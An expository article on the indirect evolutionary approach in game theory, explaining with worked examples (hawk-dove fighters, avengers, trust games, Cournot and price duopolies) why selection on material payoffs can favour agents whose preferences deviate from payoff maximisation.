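# The indirect evolution of preferences: when selection on payoffs favours agents that do not pursue payoffs

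## What is the indirect evolutionary approach?

The indirect evolutionary approach is a method in game theory for working out which preferences survive competition. Agents in its models choose what they like best, which may be revenge, a fair split, high sales or a good result for themselves. Whether their preferences spread depends on an objective measure of success, such as offspring or profit. Economists developed the method from the late 1980s on. Its best-known result is that agents who aim at objective success can end up with less of it than agents who aim at something else.

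That result runs against an old argument in economics. It holds that although real firms do not all calculate like the firms in textbooks, competition removes those that fail to behave as if they did. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote its most famous statement, from Milton Friedman in 1953: natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" that firms maximise profit. Economists often trace the idea to Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, but he claimed less. Survivors in his account need "realized positive profits, not maximum profits". They only have to beat their actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Stephen Enke made the stronger claim in 1951 that under active competition only firms at or near the optimum earn enough to survive. The indirect evolutionary approach tests whether an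 agent set on the highest payoff, and skilled at getting it, will outlast the others, as Enke's claim seems to imply.

### One turn of the loop

An agent's material payoff, or fitness, is the objective success that determines whether its kind spreads. Its subjective preferences, also called its type, are what it tries to achieve when it chooses. A payoff maximiser is an agent whose preferences match its material payoff. In any other agent, the difference between the two is called a distortion.

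An agent's preferences, together with what it expects of others, determine its behaviour. The behaviour of everyone in an encounter determines each participant's material payoff. These payoffs determine which preferences are more common in the next round, and the new mix of preferences changes whom agents meet and how they act. Güth and Kliemt (1998) stress in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* that "choices are not motivated by objective evolutionary success", even though that success depends on the choices. Selection acts on a preference only through behaviour, including the behaviour of others who interact with its holder.

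In a small game that illustrates these terms, two agents contest a resource, and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). The numbers are material payoffs to the agent choosing the row, and come from *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018).

| Own choice | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. It is strict if anyone who did so would lose. One hawk facing one dove is a strict equilibrium, since the hawk would drop from 4 to 2 by switching and the dove from 0 to −1. Two payoff maximisers with nothing to tell them apart have another equilibrium, in which each plays hawk with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, hawk and dove both yield 2/3 on average, so neither player gains by switching.

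"Gain" here means gain measured by the agent's own preferences. Suppose a second type, the fighter, enjoys a clash. It values hawk against hawk at +1 instead of −1 and every other outcome as in the table, so hawk is its better choice whatever the other player does. When a fighter meets a payoff maximiser who knows its opponent's type, the only Nash equilibrium has the fighter playing hawk and the maximiser giving way, and the fighter gets a payoff of 4. When two fighters meet, each values the clash at +1 but gets a payoff of −1, and selection depends only on the payoff.

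If fighters make up a tenth of a large population in which pairs form at random, they average 3.5 (nine-tenths of 4, less a tenth of 1). The payoff maximisers get 2/3 from one another and nothing from fighters, so they average 0.6. Under payoff-monotonic selection, meaning any process in which types with higher average material payoff grow faster than types with lower, the fighters increase. They do not take over, because the more of them there are, the more often they meet each other. At ten-thirteenths of the population, the two types earn the same. Both then average 2/13, less than a quarter of what the maximisers earned when there were no fighters.

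The fighters' advantage depends on the maximisers knowing whom they face. If types were hidden, the maximisers could respond only to the overall frequency of hawks, and a small group of fighters would earn exactly as much as the maximisers.

### Inherited strategies and inherited preferences

Ordinary evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s, has a shorter loop. Agents inherit the strategy itself and play it regardless. John Maynard Smith and George Price supplied the standard test in 1973. Let nearly everyone play $x$, let a small share $\varepsilon$ of newcomers play $y$, and write $\pi(x,y)$ for the material payoff of playing $x$ against $y$. The strategy $x$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other $y$ and every small enough $\varepsilon$,

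$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(x,x)+\varepsilon\,\pi(x,y) \;>\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(y,x)+\varepsilon\,\pi(y,y).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the inequality can hold only if $\pi(x,x)\ge\pi(y,x)$, so a stable strategy must be a best reply to itself in material terms. Alger and Weibull point out that a population playing such a strategy therefore looks just like a population of payoff maximisers in equilibrium, so this model supports Friedman's "as if" argument.

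In the game above, playing hawk two times in three passes the test. If born hawks make up a tenth of a population whose other members are born to play that mixture, the hawks average 0.50 against the residents' 0.53, so they dwindle. The fighters, by contrast, averaged 3.5 against the residents' 0.6. The invaders behave the same way in both cases, and so do the residents when they meet one another. The results differ because born mixers keep mixing when they meet a hawk, whereas payoff maximisers give way, which is their best response but lets the fighters profit.

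Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt (2003), in *From teleology to evolution*, place the indirect approach between direct evolution, with its "zero-intelligence" agents, and pure rational choice, in which selection plays no role. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, call the difference between direct and indirect evolution a matter of degree, because a modeller could always write the whole pattern of responses ("mix with mixers, yield to hawks") into a single inherited strategy.

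Formally they are right, but there is a reason to expect creatures to inherit preferences instead of long lists of instructions. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain it by comparison with a firm's owner, who delegates to a manager because the manager knows the daily business. Similarly, an inherited response can suit only conditions that lasted for many generations, while an individual can see where the food is today. The inherited part is still useful because it carries the experience of many ancestors. In their example, option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B has the odds reversed. An individual that tries each option once, keeps whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B a third of the time, whereas one born with a taste for A will always choose A.

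That argument concerns one individual facing nature, whose material payoff depends only on their own choice. Alger and Weibull observe that in such decision problems, payoff maximisers are stable against every type that behaves differently, as long as agents perceive their situation correctly. A distorted preference can raise an agent's material payoff only if someone else reacts to it.

### Fast behaviour, slow preferences

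The fighters' payoff of 3.5 depends on play having reached equilibrium before the population shares changed. Models of this kind nearly always assume this, with behaviour adapting quickly and preferences slowly. Alger and Weibull cite William Sandholm's 2001 work for this interpretation.

One benefit of the assumption is that it makes the analysis tractable. If each pair of types has exactly one equilibrium, each pair also has definite material payoffs, and the analyst can draw up a new table with types in place of strategies and apply the Maynard Smith and Price test to it. If there are several equilibria, the analyst has to decide which ones count. Alger and Weibull set a demanding standard, calling a type stable against a newcomer only if it earns strictly more than the newcomer in every equilibrium, as long as the newcomer is rare. They call a type unstable if some rare newcomer earns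 more than it does in even one equilibrium, so some types are neither stable nor unstable.

The fighter's success also depends on this assumption. It earns 4 because its opponents have learned to give way. If preferences changed as fast as habits, a fighter would spend its time among opponents still playing hawk two times in three. Fighters would then average 0.50 and the others 0.53, as the born hawks and mixers did, and fighters would be declining before anyone had learned to give way to them. So the results apply to traits that last longer than it takes others to learn about them. Huck and Oechssler accept this restriction for their own model, which they offer as an account of the preferences people bring into a laboratory, not of what they learn there.

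How slowly preferences evolve depends on how they are passed on. Inheritance can be genetic, but Huck and Oechssler also have upbringing in mind, with children taking parents or peers as models. Alger (2022) notes in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that when traits spread by teaching or imitation, the relevant measure is the number of cultural offspring, meaning the people who adopt someone's traits, whoever their parents are. Among firms, traits can spread through growth. A profitable firm that reinvests its earnings expands, so its way of making decisions governs a larger share of the market, while a firm with steady losses runs out of capital or cannot raise more.

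The formal argument is the same for all of these carriers, provided selection is payoff-monotonic. But material payoff differs between them, and economists rarely model it, using the payoffs of the game as fitness instead. This can mislead when the carriers are firms. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that the decision rules that give a firm the best chance of surviving for long differ from those that maximise its expected profit. A firm that maximises the expected present value of its dividends pays out so much that its reserves stay below some ceiling, and eventually a run of losses exceeds them. If material payoff is measured by survival, a firm that maximises profit therefore already has a distorted objective.

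### From Becker to the general theorems

Gary Becker suggested in 1976 that economists look for an evolutionary foundation for preferences instead of taking them as given. A year later, Jack Hirshleifer argued that even preferences that look arbitrary have mostly survived because they suit their environment, and in 1987 Robert Frank asked when a conscience that others can detect would benefit its owner. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method in a 1992 paper, where they modelled a simple two-player game in which reciprocity survives because the players know each other's preferences. Alger and Weibull attribute the name to a 1998 article in which Güth and Kliemt made a similar case for trustworthiness.

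Most of this early work consisted of examples, each with its own game and short list of permitted preferences. *Combining Rational Choice and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2000) proposed a general framework for two-player games with observable types. Between 2001 and 2007, three groups published theorems about whole classes of games: Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo; Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya; and Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel.

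The types a model includes can change which ones survive. Helmut Bester and Güth concluded in 1998 that payoff maximisers survive in games where more effort by one player discourages the other, but they considered only types ranging from selfish to altruistic. Two papers published in 2000, by Friedel Bolle and by Alex Possajennikov, pointed out this restriction. When the model also allows spiteful types, they survive in those games instead of payoff maximisers.

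### What the method can show about people

Experiments on the ultimatum game partly motivated the approach. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. In the pooled results that Huck and Oechssler cite, 43 per cent of proposers offered an equal split, and responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the sum. Huck and Oechssler explain this with a taste for punishing unfair offers, which spreads when people interact in small groups. Proposers in their model split the money equally because they fear rejection, as no player likes being fair.

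So an equal split does not show whether the proposer is kind or merely careful, and the same problem arises with other behaviour. In *Applying evolutionary methods in economics*, the philosopher of economics Vaios Koliofotis (2020) gives the example of tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Even if biologists established that this rule evolved in human ancestors, people who follow it might be selfish, altruistic, fond of fair outcomes or pleased with themselves for giving, and a model that selects on behaviour alone cannot separate these motives. Koliofotis thinks the indirect approach does better. Its models apply selection to preferences and eliminate those that fail, leaving particular utility functions that experimenters can test against rival ones. This advantage is limited, since a model can only eliminate preferences that its author thought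 to include.

The first of his two complaints is that the models are "ahistorical", because their builders derive which preferences would survive under stated conditions without checking whether human ancestors ever lived under them. He contrasts this with Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who examined evidence on violent deaths in the late Pleistocene and on the size of foraging bands (around 90 members, larger than most people had assumed) before settling on an explanation of human cooperation. The complaint is fair against anyone who moves straight from a stability theorem to a claim about human nature, but it has much less force when the method is used against Friedman's argument. A single sound model in which other agents survive is enough to refute the claim that competition must leave only payoff maximisers, whether or not the model resembles the Pleistocene.

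His other complaint is that the models assume agents perfectly maximise whatever they prefer, and explain only which preferences selection would favour. Nobody has shown that selection would produce perfect maximisers. In a fairly stable environment, a crude rule of thumb that is quick and needs little computation might outcompete them all.

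## How can an agent that does not pursue its own payoff end up with more of it?

An agent that always chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff from then on is easy to exploit, because others can predict what it will do. They can rob it whenever fighting back would leave it worse off than accepting the loss, and they have no reason to believe a promise that it would gain by breaking. An agent with other preferences may keep its property and have its promises believed. The commitment effect is the gain an agent makes because others, knowing how it will act, change their own behaviour.

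In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up some of its options, as long as the other side knows about it. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that hoped to scare it off now has to expect a battle. Promises can also need this kind of commitment to be believed. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise silence, but once free would have no reason to keep quiet. If the victim first gives the kidnapper a disgraceful secret that the kidnapper could reveal, the promise becomes believable and both are better off.

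Burnt bridges and guilty secrets commit people to a course of action by changing their material payoffs. Robert Frank proposed that emotions can also commit people, without changing those payoffs. His *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) examines situations in which people do better if they can bind themselves to actions that will later seem unattractive. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but being known to blush can be a great advantage where trust matters.

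Robert Frank's 1988 book *Passions within Reason* applied the idea to anger, guilt and the sense of fairness. Suppose a thief wants a briefcase worth $200, and the owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court over it. An owner who counts the cost would not go to court, so a thief who knows this steals the briefcase. If the thief expects the owner to be too angry to count the cost, he leaves the briefcase alone. Guilt makes promises believable in much the same way, since a person who would feel terrible about cheating will keep their word even when nobody could catch them. Someone whose sense of fairness makes them reject a lopsided deal, even one that is better than nothing, will tend to get better offers.

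An agent never has to carry out a threat that works, but it does have to keep a promise that works. An owner whom thieves recognise as angry therefore never goes to court, while an honest trader passes up a profitable chance to cheat in every deal.

### The avenger

A made-up game illustrates the argument. A first mover either shares, which gives both players a material payoff of 2, or takes. If it takes, the responder can yield, which gives the first mover 3 and the responder 1, or fight, which gives both 0.

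A payoff maximiser who has been robbed yields, because yielding gives it 1 and fighting gives it 0. The first mover foresees this and takes. An avenger in the responder's place would fight if robbed, because it values a fight at more than 1, although its material payoff from fighting is still 0. A first mover who knows this shares, because sharing gives it 2 and taking would give it 0. The avenger therefore gets 2, twice as much as the maximiser, and never has to fight.

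*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) distinguishes two effects of such a preference on its holder's payoff. The direct effect lowers the payoff because the holder no longer chooses what would maximise it. The indirect effect works through the opponent's reaction and can be positive. In the game, the avenger directly loses 1 whenever somebody takes (0 instead of 1) and indirectly gains 1 whenever somebody shares who would otherwise have taken (2 instead of 1).

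Suppose that avengers are rare and that a first mover recognises one with probability $p$. First movers treat an unrecognised avenger like any other responder and take. The avenger then fights and gets nothing, so on average it earns

$$2p + 0\,(1-p) = 2p,$$

while a maximiser earns 1. Avengers gain only if $p$ exceeds one half. That threshold depends on how much a victim can save by yielding. If yielding left the responder with 1.5, first movers would have to recognise avengers more than three-quarters of the time, and if it left only 0.2, one time in ten would be the break-even point. A taste for revenge therefore pays most easily where a victim who gives in loses nearly everything.

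### Letting selection choose the preference

People can hardly decide to become vengeful in the way they can decide to burn a bridge. In Güth and Yaari's 1992 model of reciprocity, selection determines players' preferences instead. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) reports that Güth and Yaari attributed the survival of reciprocity to its visibility, which turns the taste into a commitment. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) examines a game in which players who have been harmed can harm the other player in return, although too late to prevent the damage. Again, players with an incentive to retaliate had more material success.

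Selection can do the deciding in the avenger game too. Let $v$ be the value an agent puts on a fight, and let agents inherit $v$. A responder fights if $v$ is greater than 1 and yields if it is smaller, so however many values of $v$ there are, selection sees only two kinds of agent. Each agent is the first mover half the time, and in that role avengers want what everyone else wants, namely the highest payoff for themselves. If everybody can see everybody's type, each pairing has one equilibrium, with these average material payoffs to the agent in the row:

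| Own type | Other is a maximiser | Other is an avenger |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 2 | 1.5 |
| Avenger | 2.5 | 2 |

Two maximisers rob each other in turn, each getting 3 when it moves first and 1 when it moves second. An avenger also robs a maximiser when it moves first, but gets a fair share when it moves second. Two avengers always share. Against either type of opponent, an avenger averages half a unit more than a maximiser would, so under payoff-monotonic selection the share of avengers grows from any starting point until they are the whole population.

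Once the maximisers are gone, everyone averages 2, the same as when there were only maximisers. The avengers' extra earnings came from the maximisers, so they end when the maximisers disappear. Selection favours agents that earn more than their rivals, and it can do so repeatedly without anyone ending up better off.

### A conscience that others can see

Promises can do better than that, because they make possible exchanges that would otherwise not take place. Güth and Kliemt made this case with a small game of trust, a version of which appears in *Trust in the Shadow of the Courts* (Brennan, Güth and Kliemt, 1997). The first mover either keeps to itself, so that both players get $s$, or trusts the second mover. The second mover can then reward that trust, which gives both players $r$, or exploit it, which gives the first mover 0 and the second mover 1. Since $0 < s < r < 1$, both players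 prefer rewarded trust to no trust, but the second mover would do better still by exploiting it.

The trait that evolves is a conscience, $m$, which lowers the value that an exploiter puts on its own gain from 1 to $1-m$, while the material payoff remains 1. A second mover therefore rewards trust only if $m$ is greater than $1-r$. Berninghaus and colleagues point out that a weaker conscience does not change behaviour, so selection neither favours nor disfavours it relative to having none.

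If first movers can see whether a second mover has a conscience, they trust only those who do. Conscientious second movers get $r$ and the others get $s$. Both kinds do equally well as first movers, so conscience spreads through the whole population, and this time everyone ends up with a higher payoff than before.

The result changes when conscience is hidden. Let $q$ be the share of conscientious agents. First movers then trust a stranger only if $qr > s$, or equivalently $q > s/r$. Above that level, exploiters earn 1 and the conscientious earn $r$, so $q$ falls. Below it, first movers trust nobody and the two kinds earn the same, except when a first mover trusts by mistake. The exploiter then earns 1 and the conscientious agent $r$, so occasional mistakes slowly drive conscience out.

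Brennan and colleagues also let first movers pay to find out whom they are facing. Suppose, again only for illustration, that $s = 0.4$, $r = 0.8$ and a perfectly accurate test costs 0.04. Testing beats blind trust if $0.4(1-q) > 0.04$, which means $q < 0.9$. It beats refusing everyone if $0.4q > 0.04$, which means $q > 0.1$. Between those two shares, first movers test, the conscientious earn more, and $q$ climbs to 0.9. Above 0.9 the test costs more than it saves, so first movers stop testing and exploiters profit, which keeps $q$ from rising further.

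Unless information is free and perfect, some exploiters always remain. The lower limit seems to me the bigger problem for explaining how conscience began, because a few conscientious agents among exploiters gain nothing from a conscience that nobody checks for.

Berninghaus and colleagues take the question in Frank's title literally and let players choose their own conscience before the game begins. If the choice stays private, then in the only pure-strategy equilibrium everyone chooses to have none and nobody pays for information. Courts can partly replace conscience. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, they can make untrustworthy traders keep their word even when the judges are no more honest than the traders. But where trust is already low, badly run courts may help crowd out trustworthy traders.

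### Removing the conditions one at a time

The avenger gains only if others can see its preference, it cannot drop that preference when it is time to retaliate, and the other side responds to the preference. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

If nobody can recognise an avenger, then $p$ is 0, and a rare avenger earns nothing while maximisers earn 1. Hidden avengers could survive if they were already common, because once they make up more than a third of responders, taking yields less than 2 on average, so first movers share with everyone and both types get 2. But they cannot grow from rare to that share, because they earn less than maximisers until they reach it. Visibility, however, attracts mimics, which *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) describes as agents who signal a preference for cooperation and then defect on those who cooperate.

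Unselfish preferences can also raise an agent's payoff when others cannot see them, but through a mechanism other than commitment. Gamba gives an example in which two players take turns either to stop or to continue, and the joint payoff grows as they go on. Selfish players stop at the first opportunity because they expect others to do the same, so they never find out that altruists would have continued. With the payoffs she uses, altruists do better than selfish players once altruists make up more than a quarter of the population. Adriani and Sonderegger (2013) base their explanation on people's tendency to judge others by themselves. Trustworthy people expect more honesty than opportunists do and so trade more, and in some cases the extra trade makes up for what they lose by being honest.

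Next, suppose everyone can see who is an avenger, but avengers sometimes lose the desire for revenge after a robbery and yield. Let $d$ be the probability that they yield. A first mover expects $3d$ from taking and 2 from sharing, and so takes if $d$ is greater than two-thirds. If avengers always yield, they get 1, the same as maximisers. If they yield 70 per cent of the time, first movers still rob them, and they average only 0.7 because they get nothing when they fight. If they yield 60 per cent of the time, nobody robs them and they get the full 2. The preference therefore doesn't have to hold every time, as long as it holds often enough that first movers expect more from sharing than from taking. An emotion also serves better than a resolution, because someone who has merely decided to take revenge can change their mind after the robbery, when they have nothing left to gain from it.

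Finally, let a share $b$ of first movers take from everyone, out of habit or because they never look at whom they are dealing with. An avenger that is always recognised and always retaliates now gets $2(1-b)$, which is more than 1 only if fewer than half of first movers behave like this. Imperfect recognition lowers this limit. If first movers recognise avengers 80 per cent of the time, a rare avenger earns 1.12 when 30 per cent of first movers take regardless, but only 0.96 when 40 per cent do, and the taste for revenge then dies out.

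Avengers may themselves be among those who do not respond to threats. The avengers in the table above share with one another because they are as prudent as anyone when they move first. If they are instead too proud to give way to a threat, they take from other avengers too. When two of them meet, one takes, the other fights, and both get 0. An avenger then averages 2.5 against maximisers and 0 against other avengers. The first few still do better than the maximisers around them, so avengers can still spread in a population of maximisers. But like the fighters in the hawk and dove game, they do not take over. They stop growing at a quarter of the population, where both types earn 1.875, a little less than the 2 that everyone had at the start.

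### Revenge among strangers

Huck and Oechssler doubted that people can usually tell who is vengeful, since every responder would like to be thought so. In their model of the ultimatum game, proposers therefore know how many vengeful people their group contains but not who they are. Everyone in the group of $N$ plays everyone else in both roles. A proposer divides 2 units by offering either an equal split or a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Ordinary responders accept either offer, but vengeful ones reject the tiny offer because the private satisfaction of doing so outweighs $\varepsilon$.

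Let one vengeful person join a group of selfish ones. All the proposers go on making tiny offers, as it would be foolish to give up so much for the sake of one person. The avenger rejects $N-1$ offers and loses $\varepsilon$ each time. Every other member has one offer rejected and loses $2-\varepsilon$. The avenger therefore loses less than each of the others if

$$\varepsilon\,(N-1) < 2-\varepsilon, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad N < \frac{2}{\varepsilon}.$$

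With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, revenge has the advantage in groups of fewer than twenty. The formulas that Huck and Oechssler derive give these average payoffs per game in a group of ten:

| Vengeful members | Payoff to a selfish member | Payoff to a vengeful member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lone avenger earns less than it would without its taste for revenge, and it earns more than the others only because it makes them even poorer. As avengers multiply, they meet each other more often, and two avengers who make each other tiny offers both get nothing. Average payoffs keep falling until half the group is vengeful and selfish proposers switch to equal splits. With six avengers, all proposers offer equal splits, nobody rejects an offer, and selection no longer favours either type.

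In Schelling's argument, the commitment effect gives an individual avenger more than it would otherwise have had, because others treat it better than they treat its neighbours. In the hidden-type model, by contrast, proposers respond only to the group as a whole, so selfish members also benefit when fair offers finally arrive. Avengers survive until then because selection depends on their payoffs relative to those of a few rivals whom they have hurt. In a group of thirty, the first avenger would lose more over a round than each of the others, 2.9 compared with 1.9.

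A large population can escape this limit if people interact in small groups. Huck and Oechssler show that if groups always split before they reach $2/\varepsilon$ members, then as mutations become rare, proposers make fair offers almost all the time, whatever the size of the population. If groups can grow larger, some may settle on fair offers and others on selfish ones. The result also depends on proposers choosing their offers rationally. When people in the same model inherit fixed strategies instead, unfair offers prevail almost always. A selfish group then switches to fair offers only after two mutations, one that produces people who reject unfair offers and another that produces people who make fair ones. Rational proposers don't need the second mutation, because they start making fair offers once enough people reject unfair ones.

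Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that rejecting low offers brings a benefit. The main alternative is that rejections are mistakes, which selection or learning removes only slowly because turning down a small sum costs little. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) worked out what several models of this kind predict about the smallest offer people will accept. In all of them, the most common minimum should be close to zero, with higher minimums steadily rarer, but experiments do not find that pattern. They therefore reject every explanation that relies only on the low cost of mistakes. Their preferred model gives proposers a chance to learn how little a responder will accept, so people who accept less are offered less. The experiments cannot show that the taste for rejection evolved this way, because rejecting could also bring a benefit by giving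 an advantage over rivals in small groups.

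## How common are games in which a distorted objective pays?

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game of a broad, smooth kind, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion raises the agent's material payoff. Except perhaps in rare cases, payoff-monotonic selection in such games therefore does not lead to a population of payoff maximisers. This result answers the objection that early examples, such as games in which revenge raises an agent's payoff, were curiosities that depended on a convenient choice of payoffs.

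A family of distortions is a scale on which agents can differ, such as the weight they put on a rival's payoff. A positive weight means altruism, a negative weight means spite, and an agent with zero weight maximises only its own payoff. According to the theorem, on almost any such scale, some nonzero value earns an agent a higher payoff than zero does.

### A firm that likes to sell

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. If they bring $q_1$ and $q_2$ units to market, every unit sells for $12-q_1-q_2$. Each firm's material payoff is its profit. If both maximise profit, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

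Now let firm 1 also enjoy selling, so that it maximises its profit plus $t$ for every unit it sells. Firm 2 still maximises profit and knows what firm 1 is like. Their best choices, given each other's output, are

$$q_1=\frac{12+t-q_2}{2},\qquad q_2=\frac{12-q_1}{2}.$$

Solving these gives $q_1=4+\tfrac{2t}{3}$ and $q_2=4-\tfrac{t}{3}$, and the price is also $4-\tfrac{t}{3}$. Firm 1's profit, leaving out the pleasure it takes in selling, is

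$$\pi_1=\left(4+\frac{2t}{3}\right)\left(4-\frac{t}{3}\right)=16+\frac{4t}{3}-\frac{2t^2}{9}.$$

Firm 1's profit peaks at 18 when $t=3$. Firm 1 then produces 6 units and firm 2 only 3, and firm 2's profit falls from 16 to 9. Any $t$ between 0 and 6 earns firm 1 more than the 16 it would earn as a plain profit maximiser. Above 6, it produces so much that it earns less than 16.

Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 cuts its output. If firm 2 had stayed at 4 units, firm 1's extra output would have lowered its own profit by $4t^2/9$. Firm 2's cutback adds $4t/3+2t^2/9$ to firm 1's profit. At $t=3$ the loss is 4 and the gain is 6. With a milder taste for selling, $t=0.3$, the loss is only 0.04 but the gain is still 0.42.

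So far only one firm has had a distorted objective. Suppose instead that firms come from a large population in which $t$ varies, meet in random pairs and see each other's type. Firm 1 now earns

$$\pi_1=\frac{(12+2t_1-t_2)(12-t_1-t_2)}{9},$$

which is highest when $t_1=3-t_2/4$. If the population starts with every value from −4 to 4, the best $t_1$ lies between 2 and 4 whoever the rival is. A firm with a lower value than 2 earns less than one with exactly 2 against every possible rival, so its kind dwindles. Once only values from 2 to 4 are left, the best $t_1$ lies between 2 and 2.5, and after another round between 2.375 and 2.5. The range closes in on 2.4. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, a companion paper, prove that regular payoff-monotonic selection carries out this elimination from any starting mix that contains every type.

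At $t=2.4$ each firm produces 4.8 units, the price is 2.4 and each firm earns 11.52, compared with 16 when both maximised profit. Profit maximisers nevertheless cannot return, as these profits to the firm in the row show:

| Own objective | Rival maximises profit | Rival adds 2.4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 16 | 10.24 |
| Profit plus 2.4 per unit | 17.92 | 11.52 |

The table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better with one choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither made it. Buyers benefit because they get 9.6 units at a price of 2.4 instead of 8 units at a price of 4. The efficient outcome for the firms would be to produce 3 units each and earn 18 each. When any preference may arise, not just a taste for selling, an outcome as inefficient for the firms as earning 11.52 each is not stable.

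### Why a small distortion is nearly free

The general argument follows the same steps. Let agent 1 choose $x_1$ and its rival $x_2$, both from a continuous range, and let $\pi_1(x_1,x_2)$ be agent 1's material payoff. Agent 1 actually maximises

$$\pi_1(x_1,x_2)+B(x_1,x_2,t),$$

where $B$ is the distortion, which Heifetz and colleagues call a disposition, and $t$ is its degree. At $t=0$, $B$ is zero everywhere. For the firm that likes to sell, $B$ is $t\,q_1$. For an altruist, it is $t$ times the rival's payoff.

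Suppose the rival is a payoff maximiser, and write $x_1(t)$ and $x_2(t)$ for the equilibrium choices. As $t$ moves away from zero, agent 1's material payoff changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\pi_1}{dt}\right|_{t=0}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial x_1}\,x_1'(0)}_{\text{direct effect}\;=\;0}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial x_2}\,x_2'(0)}_{\text{indirect effect}}.$$

The direct effect is zero because an undistorted agent has already chosen the $x_1$ that maximises its payoff, and a curve is flat at its peak. But the rival chose $x_2$ to maximise its own payoff, so a small change in $x_2$ usually affects agent 1's payoff. In the duopoly, each extra unit firm 2 produces reduces firm 1's profit by four, and firm 2 cuts its output by a third of a unit for each unit of $t$. The indirect effect is therefore $(-4)\times(-\tfrac13)=\tfrac43$, the coefficient of $t$ in firm 1's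 profit.

A small distortion $t$ raises the agent's payoff if it has the same sign as the indirect effect, and lowers it if it has the opposite sign. So where a little altruism helps, a little spite hurts, and vice versa. The theorem therefore implies only that, on nearly every scale of distortion, small distortions in one direction are useful.

An indirect effect of exactly zero is a coincidence that a tiny change to the game can remove. If the effect is zero because the rival's action makes no difference to agent 1 at the margin, adding a tiny multiple of $x_2$ to agent 1's material payoff makes it matter. The equilibrium stays where it was, since nobody's best choice changes. If the effect is zero because the rival does not react, adding a tiny multiple of $x_1x_2$ to the rival's payoff makes its best choice depend on what agent 1 does. Games with a non-zero effect keep it under any small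 enough change. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the points on a line drawn across a page, and that an arbitrarily small change is enough to leave them. Heifetz and colleagues prove the result for families of games that a finite list of numbers can describe, then for all sufficiently smooth games, with any finite number of players.

If a population converged to payoff maximisers, almost everyone would face a maximiser. Agents with a slight distortion of the right sign would then earn more than the rest and become more common, so the population would move away from payoff maximisation again. The proof assumes that every degree of distortion is present from the start, so such agents exist.

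This rules out one destination without saying where the population goes instead, or even whether it settles down. It also leaves open how much a distortion pays. To see how little that can be, suppose the two firms' products differ, so that firm 1's price is $12-q_1-kq_2$ and firm 2's is $12-q_2-kq_1$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. Against a profit maximiser, the largest share that a taste for selling can add to firm 1's profit works out as

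$$\frac{k^4}{8(2-k^2)}.$$

With identical products, $k$ is 1 and the gain is one eighth, from 16 to 18. At $k=0.5$ the gain is less than half a per cent, and at $k=0.1$ it is about six parts in a million. Heifetz and colleagues derive a formula for the value the population settles on, $12k^2/(4+2k-k^2)$, which gives 0.63 for $k=0.5$ and 0.03 for $k=0.1$. The theorem still holds in such loosely connected markets, but the firms' accounts would be indistinguishable from those of profit maximisers. Friedman's claim would therefore be a good approximation there, though strictly false.

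### Soft firms in price competition

When firms set quantities, a firm that values sales beyond the profit they bring earns more because its rival responds by producing less. When firms set prices, the rival responds to a low price by cutting its own, so a firm gains from an objective that makes it less aggressive.

Suppose each firm sells 4 units plus the amount by which the other's price exceeds its own, so that $q_1=4-p_1+p_2$, again at no cost. Two profit maximisers charge 4, sell 4 units each and earn 16, exactly as before. If firm 1 adds $t$ per unit sold to its objective, the equilibrium prices are $p_1=4-\tfrac{2t}{3}$ and $p_2=4-\tfrac{t}{3}$. Its profit becomes

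$$\pi_1=16-\frac{4t}{3}-\frac{2t^2}{9}.$$

This is the earlier formula with the sign of the middle term reversed. The peak is again 18, but at $t=-3$, which describes a firm that treats every sale as if it cost 3. The firm charges 6, and its rival responds by raising its own price to 5.

Heifetz and colleagues give a general rule for the sign of the distortion that survives selection. It is the product of three signs: whether a higher action by the rival helps or hurts the agent, whether the rival responds to a higher action by raising or lowering its own, and whether the distortion raises or lowers the agent's action. Under quantity competition, higher output by the rival hurts the firm (minus), the rival cuts its output when the firm raises its own (minus), and a taste for selling raises the firm's output (plus), so the product is positive. Under price competition, a higher price set by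 the rival helps the firm (plus), the rival raises its price when the firm does (plus), and a taste for selling lowers the firm's price (minus), so the product is negative.

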